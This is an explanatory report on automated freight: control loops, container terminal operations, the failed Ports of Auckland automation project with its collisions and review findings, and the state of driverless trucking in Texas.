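# Autonomous ports, freight corridors and industrial parks: how they run under closed-loop control, how they fail and how they could be overseen

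## What does it mean for a port, freight route or industrial park to run itself?

Freight automation is the use of software and machines to move and process goods with little or no human involvement. Its main settings are container ports, the roads and railways that carry containers inland, and industrial parks, where neighbouring factories share roads, pipes and power. In each, software can measure conditions, choose an action and send the command straight to a crane, truck, train or valve. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis, in their online textbook on port economics, date the push to automate container terminals to the 1990s, when world trade surged. They report that 71 major terminals were fully or partially automated in 2024, about 8.3% of all terminals worldwide.

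Running a terminal takes thousands of decisions a day, and software may make some of them while people make the rest. People in the trade call such a site autonomous, or say that it runs itself, but an outsider can't learn much from either phrase. The easiest way to see how the decisions are split is to follow one container.

### One container from ship to factory

Suppose the container holds raw material for a chemical plant. At the quay, a ship-to-shore crane lifts it off the ship. A driver may sit in the crane's cab, or a remote operator (a person away from the machine who monitors it, answers its requests or drives it) may look after several cranes from a control room. A dispatcher or a program then chooses a vehicle to take the container to the storage yard. The terminal operating system, the software that plans where containers go and in what order they move, picks a slot in the stacks,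 and a stacking crane, with or without a driver, sets the container down there.

To collect a container, a haulier's driver books an appointment and arrives at the gate, where cameras read the container's number and radio tags identify the equipment. Software can check the visit and let the truck through, but a person still drives it. *Types of Automated Terminals*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, describes a "completely automated terminal" in which trucks crossing the gate are the only part of the operation that is not automated.

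If the container leaves by rail instead, people and software share control of the line. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes a rail control centre whose staff issue high-level commands. The control system can also stop a train by itself to keep it out of a section that is flooded or occupied by another train. At the chemical plant, engineers choose the operating conditions for the process, and automatic controllers maintain them. Somebody at the plant also decided, days or weeks earlier, to order the material.

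### The control loop

The automatic steps in that journey depend on control loops. In a control loop, a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the reading with a set point (the value the operator wants) and works out a command to reduce the difference, and an actuator, such as a motor or valve, carries out the command. The cycle then repeats. According to NIST, such loops are found throughout operational technology, the general name for the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

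Take a yard vehicle climbing a ramp with a set point of 20 km/h. Its speed sensor reads 17, so the error is 3, and the controller has to decide how much more power to give the motor. One of the most common methods is the PID controller, which adds up three terms:

u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫ e(t) dt + K_d · de(t)/dt

Here e is the gap between the desired and the measured speed, u is the command to the motor, and an engineer tunes the three constants K. The proportional term increases power as the gap widens, but on its own it can leave the vehicle climbing the ramp at slightly under 20. The integral term accumulates the gap over time and keeps adding power until the gap closes. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing, so the controller can start correcting for a change before the gap has fully developed. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the opening chapter of Åström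 and Murray's control textbook, adds that badly designed feedback can itself make a system unstable.

A system is open-loop if it has no path from measurement back to command. For example, yard lights on a timer come on at six whether or not it is dark.

A port, freight route or industrial park runs itself, or operates in closed loop, when software carries out its own decisions without a person approving each one. In advisory mode, software recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. In manual operation, people make the decisions and carry them out. This definition of closed loop is narrower than the engineering one, in which a person who reads a gauge and turns a valve can also close the loop.

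### Which truck goes to which crane?

The routine choice of a truck's next job shows the difference. When a truck in the terminal finishes a job, several cranes may be waiting for a truck. According to Tan, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *PGU-SGP*, terminals at first assigned each truck to a particular quay crane. When conditions changed, staff adjusted the rules by hand and often missed better options because they could explore only a few.

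Tan and colleagues' method uses a process modelled on evolution to produce a formula for assigning tasks to trucks. A computer generates many candidate formulas, tests them in simulated terminals, then recombines and varies the ones that move the most containers per hour. Each formula is a short calculation using live measurements from the terminal. When a truck falls idle, the formula scores every available task, and the truck gets the one with the lowest score. In one illustration, three tasks score 178.9, 230.4 and 184.7, so the truck gets the first.

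A dispatcher working manually notices that a crane has no trucks queuing and radios a driver to go there. In advisory mode, the dispatcher sees the three scores on a screen and accepts or overrules the top choice. Under closed-loop operation, the system sends the order as soon as the truck is free, and the dispatcher finds out afterwards, if at all.

Both computerised cases use the same formula, but the result may differ. In another of Tan and colleagues' illustrations, an evolved formula gives top priority to a task that a rule written by human experts ranks last of three. A dispatcher who knows the experts' rule would probably hesitate, rightly or wrongly, but without a dispatcher the truck goes straight to the task. Because the formulas are selected for containers per hour, anything else counts only if engineers have built it into the formula or the simulation.

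None of this requires a driverless truck. Software can assign work in a closed loop while people do the driving, because a driver can follow orders that no human issued.

### Three levels of control

Control loops are nested, with one loop supplying the set point for the next. NIST says their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Freight control can usefully be divided into three levels, the slowest of which has cycles longer than that range.

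At the lowest level of control, a machine steers and brakes in fractions of a second, so nobody could usefully approve each braking. Six driverless trucks began regular work at Hong Kong's Kwai Tsing terminals in 2026. The terminal's director of operations says in The Standard's *HK debuts zero-emission autonomous truck fleet at Kwai Tsing terminals* that they slow or stop automatically when their sensors detect an obstacle.

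The site controller is the software layer above the machines that assigns work and routes to all of them, over seconds to minutes. The Finnish crane maker Konecranes, for example, sells its *TEAMS Equipment Control System (ECS)* as a layer between the terminal operating system and the automated equipment. The controller's calculations may have to be much faster than the work they start. *Towards a Digital Twin Modeling Method for Container Terminal Port* (2025) notes that assigning vehicles, choosing storage slots and sequencing cranes often require an answer within fractions of a second.

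The top level is planning across sites over hours to days, which covers when a ship will berth, which train has room and when the factory will run short. Separate companies make these decisions. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes software called port community systems that automatically shares data on container movements among the firms involved. This gives their planners the same information, but it falls far short of committing a shipping line, a railway and a factory to one plan.

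Each level of control sets the goal for the level below it. A sailing time becomes a deadline for the site controller, the deadline becomes a destination for a vehicle, and the destination becomes a speed and a steering angle. Some levels can be automatic while others are not. CBS News describes a semi-automated terminal as one where people drive the containers from berth to yard and the stacking equipment works automatically. Calling a site closed-loop is therefore unclear unless the level is specified.

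### Four technologies under one word

"Autonomous" also covers four technologies that work quite differently.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. *PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites "first come, first served" and "shortest queue first" as typical rules for dispatching vehicles. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but a terminal with a different layout or equipment may need new rules, which specialists have to write.

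Optimisation software searches for the best answer to a problem stated in mathematics. For routing a fleet, Hu and colleagues write it as

minimise Σ_v Σ_(i,j) d_ij · x_vij

where d_ij is the length of the road from junction i to junction j, and x_vij is 1 if vehicle v takes that road and 0 if it does not. A constraint makes every vehicle that enters a junction leave it again, except at its start and destination. The solver then finds the routes with the lowest total distance. It works only on the problem as stated: a road that closed this morning stays available to the solver until somebody, or some other program, takes it out of the network.

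Learned perception software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the machine's surroundings. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing out every rule. The machine may then brake according to a fixed rule. Site controllers can also use learning, and some experimental dispatching systems learn by trial and error which assignments work well. These systems need large amounts of data from the particular terminal, and more training if they are moved to another. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, official guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of bringing AI into such settings.

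The newest systems are general-purpose AI agents, which use large language models to take instructions in everyday language and carry them out with software tools. Hu and colleagues built one that writes dispatching programs. A single language model retrieves worked examples, drafts the mathematics, writes the code, then runs the code and corrects errors. They tested it on a desktop computer with a map of 20 junctions and 30 vehicles, using 45 instructions about road closures, roads barred to certain trucks and compulsory routes for dangerous goods. All 45 programs ran, and 42 gave the right answer.

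In all three failures, the agent's program ran without crashing but solved the wrong problem. In one, it confined a vehicle to a designated route for the entire journey when the instruction covered only a stretch of it. The agent corrects itself when code crashes, so it did not detect this misreading. Hu and colleagues caught the errors by comparing each answer with one that a human expert had worked out beforehand. A terminal using the agent to replace its experts would not have those answers. Successes rose from 13 of 15 with everyday wording to 14 with an engineer's wording and 15 with formal mathematics. The paper concludes that the user's expertise makes no significant difference, but with samples this small a statistical test could easily miss a real one. The agent did not decide which truck should serve which crane, because every vehicle already had its task and the program only chose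 the roads.

A working site can combine several of these technologies, even in one vehicle, so the word "AI" in a press release is little help in working out what software controls.

### Where the machines may work

An automated system's operating domain is the places, speeds, weather and traffic it is designed for. For road vehicles, this is usually called the operational design domain. Ports keep the domain narrow. According to the trade outlet Robotics and Automation News, autonomous port vehicles work inside electronically fenced areas, under strict speed limits and continuous supervision.

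An exclusion zone is an area that people may enter only after somebody has stopped the machines in it or moved them away. At Norfolk International Terminals in Virginia, a physical barrier separates the stacking cranes from road trucks. S&P Global reports that this lowers the chance of heavy equipment hitting drivers and dock workers.

Mixed traffic means driverless and human-driven vehicles, and often people on foot, sharing the same ground. At the Port of Felixstowe in England, driverless trucks run beside human-driven equipment and receive routing instructions over a private 5G network, and an order in July 2026 takes the fleet to 100, according to Fleetpoint's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100*. The driverless trucks in Hong Kong have no cab, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong’s First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026), but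 people still drive about 90% of the trucks around them.

A safe state is the condition a system should enter after a fault. For a yard truck, that usually means standing still. A chemical reactor has to be cool and at low pressure, and switching off its controls may not get it there.

### Why operators automate

Terminal operators told GAO that they weigh labour, costs, priorities and operations, and that the balance differs between terminals. Rodrigue and colleagues report expectations that operating expenses would fall by 25% to 50% and productivity would rise by up to 30%, but say these "remain unfulfilled". They also note that a new machine saves on labour only if the operator can reduce the size of the work gang, which labour agreements may not allow.

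Apart from cutting labour costs, an operator may automate to keep a terminal working where the workforce is ageing or crane drivers are hard to find and train. Others want steady operation more than speed. Robotics and Automation News lists stable throughput and predictable costs among the main benefits, and argues that very large ports with high, regular volumes gain the most.

Automation can improve safety by keeping workers away from machines that could crush them. The port officials, operators and other industry figures whom GAO interviewed agreed on this, but disagreed about automation's effects on performance and jobs. GAO also searched for studies published since 2018 and found too few to support broad conclusions, so the agreement on safety is based more on experience and judgement than on measurement.

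Some of the best-known sites are still at the planning stage. DP World uses more than 900 vehicles to move containers at Jebel Ali in Dubai and has signed an agreement to introduce driverless technology there. Blueconomy's *DP World punta sui mezzi senza conducente* reports that the technology supplier expects its first commercial use in Dubai by the end of 2027, with no date yet for Jebel Ali.

It is unconfirmed whether any place has joined a port, corridor and industrial park into one chain that runs itself. Rodrigue and colleagues describe no such chain, but they were studying terminals, not looking for one. They treat automated trains as already real, since trains run on their own tracks, but describe driverless trucks between a terminal and its inland customers only as "a distinct possibility". The Felixstowe trucks never leave the port.

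## How does an automated container terminal work, and does it deliver?

In a container terminal, software and machines can already move a container most of the way from ship to truck without a driver. Rodrigue and colleagues call a terminal fully automated if both the stacking yard and the vehicles that run between the quay and the yard are automated. This definition does not cover the quay cranes or the gate, so people may still work at both.

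### One container, four handovers

Every container handover requires an exchange of messages. TIC4.0's *Terminal Automation Topology according to IEC 62264 (ISA-95)* (2025), a white paper from an industry standards body, lists orders, commands and status updates among the messages that flow between the terminal operating system and the equipment control system, the trade's usual name for a site controller. The process begins before the ship arrives. Following the Hamburg operator HHLA, TIC4.0 starts it with a customer's order, which identifies the container, the carrier and the job, such as loading or discharge. Terminals divide the later decisions in different ways, but a common arrangement works as follows.

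Suppose container 417 is on a ship due tonight. Planners use the terminal operating system to decide which quay crane will lift it, where it falls in the unloading sequence, and which block of the yard it will go to. The crane receives a job instruction with the container's number, its position on the ship and the lane to set it down in. Meanwhile, the site controller chooses a vehicle and calculates when it must leave to reach that lane on time. The crane's controls limit the load's swing and slow its descent near the bottom, and an operator often handles the last few metres. Once 417 is on the vehicle, the crane reports the job complete.

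That report releases the vehicle. The site controller sends it a route and reserves each stretch of road so that no other vehicle can enter until this one has passed. The vehicle controls only its own steering, acceleration and braking. It keeps reporting its position so that the site controller can free the road behind it.

At the yard, the terminal operating system assigns a slot, such as the third tier of row 4 in block 8. The site controller picks the lane where the vehicle will meet the stacking crane and adds the job to the crane's queue. Because the vehicle may have stopped a few centimetres out of position, the crane measures where the container is before lifting it. The vehicle's report that it is empty must then match the crane's report that container 417 is in its slot. If the crane puts the container one row over but reports the assigned slot, the terminal loses it among thousands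 of similar boxes.

The last handover starts with the haulier's booking. When the truck reaches the gate, the terminal operating system checks that container 417 is free to leave and tells the driver where to park. The site controller schedules the stacking crane, which first moves any containers on top of 417. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Guided Vehicles and Automated Stacking Cranes* notes that these cranes can load from both ends of a stack, so trucks can collect at one end while guided vehicles deliver at the other. The order closes when the gate records the truck leaving.

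A delay at any handover can hold up the ship. If n vehicles serve a quay crane and each round trip takes T minutes, the crane can make at most

r = min(c, 60n / T)

lifts an hour, where c is the rate it could reach with a vehicle always waiting. Five vehicles on ten-minute trips allow 30 lifts an hour. If a slow handover at the stack adds two minutes to each trip, the same five vehicles allow only 25, however fast the crane is. A sixth vehicle would restore the rate, but it would also add to the queue at the stack.

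The type of vehicle also affects whether the crane has to wait. An ordinary guided vehicle is a flat platform that can't lift anything, so the crane and vehicle have to meet to transfer a container. A straddle carrier is a tall wheeled frame that drives over a container and picks it up between its legs, so the crane can leave containers on the ground for it and keep working.

### Fenced zones and mixed traffic

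Driverless guided vehicles move containers at Rotterdam's Maasvlakte and at the big automated terminals at Yangshan in Shanghai and Tuas in Singapore. At Maasvlakte, they work inside a fenced exclusion zone. ICT's *Port Logistics Process Control System for Automated Container Terminals*, a supplier's brochure, describes a strict separation in which road trucks cannot enter the straddle carriers' area and straddle carriers cannot enter the areas for guided vehicles and stacking cranes. Containers pass between these areas only at transfer points.

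Fencing people out of the area where guided vehicles work simplifies the software, because a vehicle can stop for anything unexpected without working out whether it is a person. But the operator gives up land for the fenced zone and its transfer points, and loses working time whenever somebody needs to go in. Such a zone is easiest to set up at a new terminal. Rodrigue and colleagues warn that an operator converting an existing terminal loses capacity during the work and has to manage automated and manual systems side by side.

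Mixed traffic avoids much of that rebuilding by relying on equipment in the vehicle. According to FleetPoint, the driverless trucks at Felixstowe use several cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An automatic station swaps a flat battery for a charged one in five or six minutes. The number of trucks in service is unconfirmed. The chairman of Westwell, the supplier, speaks of "100 autonomous trucks in operation", but that total includes the trucks in the July order. Port Strategy's *Felixstowe scales autonomous truck fleet* (2026) has a photograph of the latest batch at the port, which shows that the trucks were delivered but not that they are in daily use.

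Hong Kong is moving more slowly. Trials began in mid-2023, and six driverless trucks now work between Terminals 4 and 6, where staff can halt them with emergency stop rods. The Standard reports that the operator intends to add more at Terminals 7, 8 and 9 but has set no target. The operator says the trucks match conventional ones in speed and load and gain efficiency from better routes and less idling. FleetPoint likewise credits the Felixstowe system with improvements in safety and handling efficiency. Both claims come from companies with an interest in the technology, and neither comes with figures. A port that runs driverless and human-driven trucks on the same ground could provide a very good comparison by publishing containers per hour and collisions per kilometre for each on the same shifts.

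### Productivity, cost and injuries

The best-known performance figures come from a 2018 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed the industry on its expectations of automation and the results. *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), a history of the Auckland project discussed below, quotes the figures. Companies expected operating expenses to fall by 25% to 55% and productivity to rise by 10% to 35%. In the survey, expenses at automated ports fell by 15% to 35%, but productivity also fell, by 7% to 15%.

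Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on where a terminal falls in these ranges. If the saving applies to the total operating cost and the lost productivity means fewer containers, a terminal with the smallest saving and the largest productivity loss spends 85% as much to move 85% as many containers. Its operating cost per container is unchanged, and it still has to pay for the equipment. A terminal with the largest saving and the smallest loss spends 65% as much to move 93% as many containers, which cuts its operating cost per container by about 30%.

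The International Transport Forum, the OECD's transport body, compared automated ports with conventional ones in 2021. In the passages that Haworth and Smith reproduce, it concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive, and that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size matter more. This is evidence against the larger claims made for automation, but a comparison between ports can't isolate automation's effect. Rodrigue and colleagues find automation mostly at hubs where ships exchange containers, at sites that cannot expand and at new terminals. These facilities would probably differ from the average port even without automation.

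The Forum found little robust data to show that automation reduces injuries overall. Rodrigue and colleagues consider automated terminals safer, as do the people GAO interviewed. Both positions may be right, because keeping people out of the yard prevents them from being crushed there, but a terminal's injury rate also depends on its maintenance crews and on the areas where people still drive.

Haworth and Smith blame disappointing results for the small number of automated terminals. Rodrigue and colleagues also cite the upfront cost, the shortage of skilled staff, the disruption caused by converting a terminal, and existing labour contracts. They expect adoption to speed up once about a quarter of terminals have some automation, roughly three times the present share.

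### Auckland's plan

Ports of Auckland, which is owned by Auckland Council, runs the Fergusson Container Terminal in New Zealand. By 2015 the company was short of space and had lost a court case over extending a wharf. According to Haworth and Smith, it announced in August 2016 that it would automate the terminal by 2019 with 27 automated straddle carriers from Terex Port Solutions, now part of Konecranes. People would still drive the carriers under the quay cranes, while the automated ones would serve the yard and road trucks. The company expected annual capacity to rise from 900,000 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, in which a forty-foot container counts as two) to 1.6 or 1.7 million. It also expected to need up to 50 fewer stevedores, the workers who load and unload ships.

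A rough formula shows how much the plan demanded:

annual capacity = storage slots × 365 / average days each container stays

The new carriers could stack containers four high instead of three, which adds a third more slots and raises capacity from 900,000 to 1.2 million. To reach 1.6 million, each slot would also have to turn over a third faster. That is harder with taller stacks, because the container a truck is collecting is more likely to be under others.

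Most automated terminals are built on empty land, but Auckland had none to spare, so contractors dug trenches, relaid paving and installed cables while ships were still unloading alongside. Tony Gibson, the port's chief executive, compared it to "having heart surgery while you're playing tennis". The company estimated that the work cut terminal capacity by about 20% in 2018, and a logistics firm put the loss at 20% to 30%. During testing, the port ran no more than six automated carriers at a time. The system went live in June 2020 and had begun serving ships by September.

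By March 2021 the automated system had handled 80 ships and about 50,000 containers. Haworth and Smith compare this with about 650,000 for the whole port over the same nine months and conclude that the manual yard, which had two-thirds of the ground, did over 90% of the work. But their total seems to be in TEU, since the port handled 818,238 TEU in the full year. If the 50,000 are whole containers, many of them forty-footers, the automated share would be somewhat higher than they say, but still well below the third of the terminal that the system occupied. Gibson maintained that the automated carriers turned containers around as fast as the manual ones, apart from some software and productivity "glitches".

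### The collisions

In late November 2020, an automated carrier weighing about 70 tonnes failed to turn left, drove over a low retaining wall and hit a container. A port spokesman, Matt Ball, told the public broadcaster RNZ that the control system had become overloaded. The port stopped all 27 machines while it investigated and updated the software.

Ball said that nobody had been in danger. The carriers worked inside a geofence, a virtual boundary that stops machines from leaving. It ran on a different system from the driving software, and the port had tested it more rigorously. Separating the two is sound engineering, because a bug in the driving software then shouldn't disable the geofence. But a geofence protects only the people outside it, and doesn't keep a carrier on its route inside. Ball's account also doesn't make clear whether the geofence, another safeguard or the impact stopped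 the carrier. He described the accident as more or less what the port might expect from a system still under test.

The next reported failure came in February 2021, when a stack of containers tipped over and jammed beneath a carrier's lifting frame, according to the Maritime Union of New Zealand (2021). The union blamed yard software that allowed 40-foot containers to be stacked on top of 20-foot ones. A month later CHASNZ, a construction safety trust, completed its *POAL Independent Health and Safety Review* (2021), carried out after a worker's death. In a passage quoted by Haworth and Smith, the review found that the automation project could not make a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the carriers were acceptably safe. The trust acknowledged that it had worked quickly and not to evidential standards. Even so, the port should have had a safety case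 before the carriers began serving ships about six months earlier.

At about three in the morning on 17 June 2021, a software fault caused a carrier to hit a stacked container with the one it was carrying. The port again said that the geofence had kept people safe. Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* reports that this time the port also said a repeat could put somebody at risk, and that it suspended automated work. The port expanded the manual yard and kept a smaller area for testing.

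Managers set a new target of March 2022 and began a wider round of tests that January, but they missed the target. In June 2022 a new board and a new chief executive, Roger Gray, cancelled the project, which still had no end date, according to 1News' *$65m down the drain as Auckland Port ditches automation project* (2022). Gray said they cancelled it because the software was not stable and the carriers could not run at the speed the port needed. The carriers had served 120 ships in two years.

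The port kept the new wharf and cranes but expected to write off about NZ$65 million, mostly for the software and guidance system. The final write-off was NZ$63.1 million, which pushed the company to a NZ$10.3 million loss for the year, interest.co.nz reports. Estimates of the project's full cost range from NZ$330 million to NZ$400 million, but the port has not published a total.

Haworth and Smith put the damage to the port and the wider economy at more than NZ$1.2 billion. About NZ$1 billion of that is an economist's estimate of the cost of late cargo, but the inputs they report give a lower figure. A five-day delay to 3.4 million tonnes of imports a year, at NZ$1 per tonne per hour, costs about NZ$0.6 billion over the 18 months in question. The economist's estimate also includes any delay the pandemic caused.

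### What the Binns review found

At the mayor's request, the new board commissioned Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, to review how the company had chosen and managed the project. His September 2022 report is mostly about management, but several findings concern the software. According to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022), the business case included few tests of its assumptions, and Binns judged its most significant shortcoming to be the lack of any IT risk analysis.

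The contract made matters worse. The NZ Herald reports that it lacked adequate guarantees of the software's performance and left the port with any risk in integrating the software with its own systems. This is a large risk at a terminal, because each handover depends on the terminal operating system, the site controller and the machines having the same location for every container. A product that works well at another port may fail when it has to exchange messages with different software. With performance guarantees, the supplier would have had to share the cost of fixing such a failure. Binns also found that nobody appeared to have told the board that the guarantees were missing.

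The chosen supplier had advised the company as a consultant since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the solution it later sold. The project team worked apart from the rest of the business and lacked senior staff with experience of the terminal's operations, so few people could challenge those assumptions.

Binns's most worrying finding for safety is that somebody changed vital criteria to make the acceptance tests easier to pass, for no reason Binns could identify. A buyer uses these tests to decide whether a system is ready. Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked on the automated carriers, told Haworth and Smith's interviewer that he had seen the machines make movements nobody had programmed, and that testing carried on anyway to meet the timeline.

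### The unions' account and the former leaders' reply

The Maritime Union says it warned the company from the start. It had found no automated terminal that moved containers faster than a manual one, and it pointed out that carriers with drivers could also stack four high. Management gave the union two briefings on a decision it had already made. After a bitter dispute in 2012 over contracting out stevedores' work, the union saw automation as another attempt to weaken it. Haworth and Smith largely agree, but the International Transport Workers' Federation, which had opposed the project alongside the Maritime Union, commissioned their report.

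Their most serious argument is that automation made the manual yard more dangerous. It took space from the yard but did too little work in return, so managers pressed drivers to make up the difference. With job cuts planned, the company had also stopped replacing people who left, and by November 2020 it was 50 to 80 workers short. The rate of injuries that required time off tripled between 2018 and 2021. The quay cranes' average rate fell from about 36 moves an hour in 2018 to about 25 in 2021.

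Three workers died at the port between 2018 and 2022, none because of an automated machine. In August 2018 a manual straddle carrier tipped over and fatally injured its driver. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality* says the port had failed to act on worryingly high numbers of tip alarms, which sound when a carrier corners too fast. Two years later a container fell from a crane and killed a 31-year-old man, and the port company pleaded guilty to two health and safety charges (Sharp, 2023, *Maritime New Zealand v Port of Auckland Limited*). The third man fell from a height on a docked ship in April 2022.

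Haworth and Smith attribute the deaths to managers who put the automation project ahead of safety. This explanation doesn't fit the first death very well, because no automated carrier was in service in August 2018 and the bonus scheme that rewarded fast driving dated from 2012. At most, construction work had already reduced the space in the yard. The argument is more convincing for the rise in injuries after 2019, when the terminal had less usable space and too few drivers.

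Gibson and the former chair, Liz Coutts, reject Binns's conclusions. They insist that the project could have succeeded and blame the pandemic and the workers' attitude. Closed borders did make it hard to bring in specialist technicians. Haworth and Smith reply that New Zealand's other ports also had a pandemic and unionised workforces, without comparable trouble. However, Auckland is usually the first New Zealand port on a ship's route, so delays from overseas reach it first, which weakens the comparison. The former leaders have a harder time explaining what happened before the pandemic. Container volumes fell by 3.5% in the year to June 2019, and the company had committed itself to the project in 2016 with an untested business case.

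People still disagree about whether the automated carriers would have worked with more time. Former directors remain convinced that the board should not have cancelled the project, according to Forkliftaction's *Lessons from automation failure* (2022). Binns had no mandate to rule on the cancellation, but he called it understandable, given two independent reports that the new board had commissioned beforehand.

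## How do driverless freight corridors work on road and rail?

A freight corridor is a long-distance route that carries goods between ports, depots and factories. On a driverless corridor, software drives the trucks or trains for most of the way. Inside a container terminal, the site controller reserves each stretch of road before a vehicle enters it. Nobody can do that on a public highway, so a driverless truck must use its own sensors to check, many times a second, whether the lane ahead is free. Railway signalling reserves the track, much as the controller reserves road in a terminal. This largely explains why the mining company Rio Tinto has hauled iron ore with driverless trains since 2018, while the driverless trucks in Texas still number in the dozens.

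### From depot to depot

Suppose a driverless truck has to haul a refrigerated trailer overnight from a distribution centre in Dallas to another in Houston, along Interstate 45. Before it leaves, a technician at the depot checks the tyres, brakes, lights and coupling, as a human driver would, and also cleans and tests the sensors. With nobody in the cab to smell a hot brake, instruments have to detect the faults a driver would have noticed on the way.

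Dispatch begins with an order that names the trailer, the destination and the delivery time. Before releasing the truck, the operator checks that the whole trip falls within the operating domain, including the weather and any roadworks. That domain grows with each version of the software. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that the first commercial release from the developer Aurora Innovation covered only daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later releases added night driving and the road west to El Paso.

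The depots are usually near the highway. According to FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas*, Aurora's system drives between distribution centres for the food distributor McLane, and McLane's own drivers make the local deliveries. The automated truck therefore avoids most of the awkward driving, such as reversing into a restaurant's yard.

A driverless truck typically combines cameras, radar and lidar. Software compares their readings with a stored map to find the truck's position in its lane, then lists nearby objects and predicts where each will go. A planner generates several possible paths, rejects any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule, and scores the rest for safety margin, progress and smoothness. The truck steers and brakes to follow the highest-scoring path for a fraction of a second before the cycle repeats.

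For example, suppose the sensors detect a truck stopped on the shoulder. The planner can stay in the lane, slow down or move left. A car in the left lane is 60 m behind and travelling 4 m/s faster. Changing lanes takes six seconds, which would shrink the gap to 36 m, so the planner has to check whether that is enough room or whether the truck should slow down and wait. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads* reports that a driverless truck on a Texas highway changed lanes to give a stopped truck more room, and that the trucks cannot sound their horns by themselves.

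A remote operator can help with decisions that can wait, such as whether the truck may cross a line of cones to get round a crash, but is too slow to help with sudden hazards, because a truck at 65 mph covers 29 m every second. Xiaodi Hou, chief executive of the trucking company Bot Auto, says in Fox News' *Humanless big rig completes first US freight run* that its safety design never needs a person to notice, decide or react within one minute. The truck's own software therefore has to deal with everything that happens in that minute, during which the truck would cover about 1.7 km.

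If the truck can't continue, it has to reach a safe state without help. Hou describes it slowing down, making space around itself and stopping, or continuing briefly if there is a safer place to stop. It may have to do this with a failed computer or faulty brakes. That is why the engineering firm Roush is installing backup systems in Aurora's newest trucks, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026).

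A truck stopped on a dark shoulder is still a danger to other traffic. US rules require the driver to set out warning triangles, which a driverless truck can't do. A German investors' page, *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), reports that federal authorities have granted a five-year exemption allowing warning lights on the cab instead. Somebody still has to drive out to repair or collect the truck.

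### Who is aboard in Texas?

News reports call trucks "autonomous" or "driverless" whether they carry a safety driver, an observer or nobody at all. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and can take over. An observer rides along but isn't there to drive. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| Company | Route | Who is aboard | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Dallas–Houston, Fort Worth–Phoenix and others | Nobody behind the wheel of the newest trucks, sometimes staff in the rear seat; observers in some older trucks | More than 500,000, by its own count |
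| Bot Auto | Houston–Dallas area | Nobody, on a run announced in April | 230 on that run; total unconfirmed |
| Kodiak, highway | Dallas–Laredo | Safety driver | None confirmed |
| Kodiak, oilfield | Permian Basin, West Texas | Nobody | Unconfirmed |
| Volvo | Dallas–Oklahoma City and Dallas–Houston | Safety driver on the Oklahoma route; no driverless service confirmed on either | None confirmed |
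| PlusAI | Dallas–Laredo, in trucks built by International | Safety driver in trials | None confirmed |

Aurora had counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but it probably drove many of them with somebody in the cab. After the company began driverless service in spring 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora's new International trucks, which have nobody behind the wheel, entered service only in July 2026. Aurora told Lockridge's magazine that the observers do not interact with a truck in driverless mode. If they never intervened, the software did all the driving. But miles driven with an observer provide less evidence about what happens when a truck breaks down with nobody aboard, because a person was already there to help.

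Bot Auto's claim to a first depends on having no safety driver, no observer and no reliance on a remote operator to step in quickly. Its *Houston, We Don't Have a Problem* (2026) describes a 230-mile commercial delivery made under those conditions, which Grayson Brulte, an industry analyst, followed from pickup to delivery. A single delivery shows that the trip is possible, but a customer choosing a haulier would want to know how many trips the company has attempted and how many it has finished.

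Kodiak's customers have run trucks in the Permian Basin oilfield with nobody in the cab since December 2024. On Kodiak's 435-mile route between Dallas and Laredo, which opened in September 2026, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*. Kodiak intends to remove the driver when it completes its safety case for long-haul work. At the end of September it rated that case 96% ready, meaning that 96% of the claims and evidence were materially complete. The figure doesn't measure the probability that the truck is safe, and the unfinished part could easily be the hardest.

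Volvo's announcements are especially easy to misread because it builds the trucks but uses other companies' driving systems. Its run for AVI-SPL, an audiovisual equipment firm, carries a safety driver, although headlines called it driverless. FreightWaves describes the 200-mile route to Oklahoma City, which uses Aurora's system, as running five days a week under supervision. WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026) reports that Volvo and the Canadian developer Waabi began carrying freight between the two cities in October for Warp, a logistics company. A Russian-language report from December, *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026), states that Waabi has not begun driverless operation and plans to start in 2027, first on a Volvo truck.

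PlusAI supplies the driving system for International's own automated trucks. Land Line's *Texas going big with autonomous infrastructure* (2026) reports that International has tested them on Interstate 35 between Dallas and Laredo. International also builds trucks for Aurora, so an onlooker can't tell from the badge whose software is driving.

Driverless trucks appeal to hauliers because they save time. Aurora's 1,000-mile run from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 15 hours. US rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel, with a half-hour break, before a 10-hour rest, so a lone driver at the same speed would need about 25.5 hours. Two drivers taking turns could nearly match the driverless truck, but the haulier would have to pay both.

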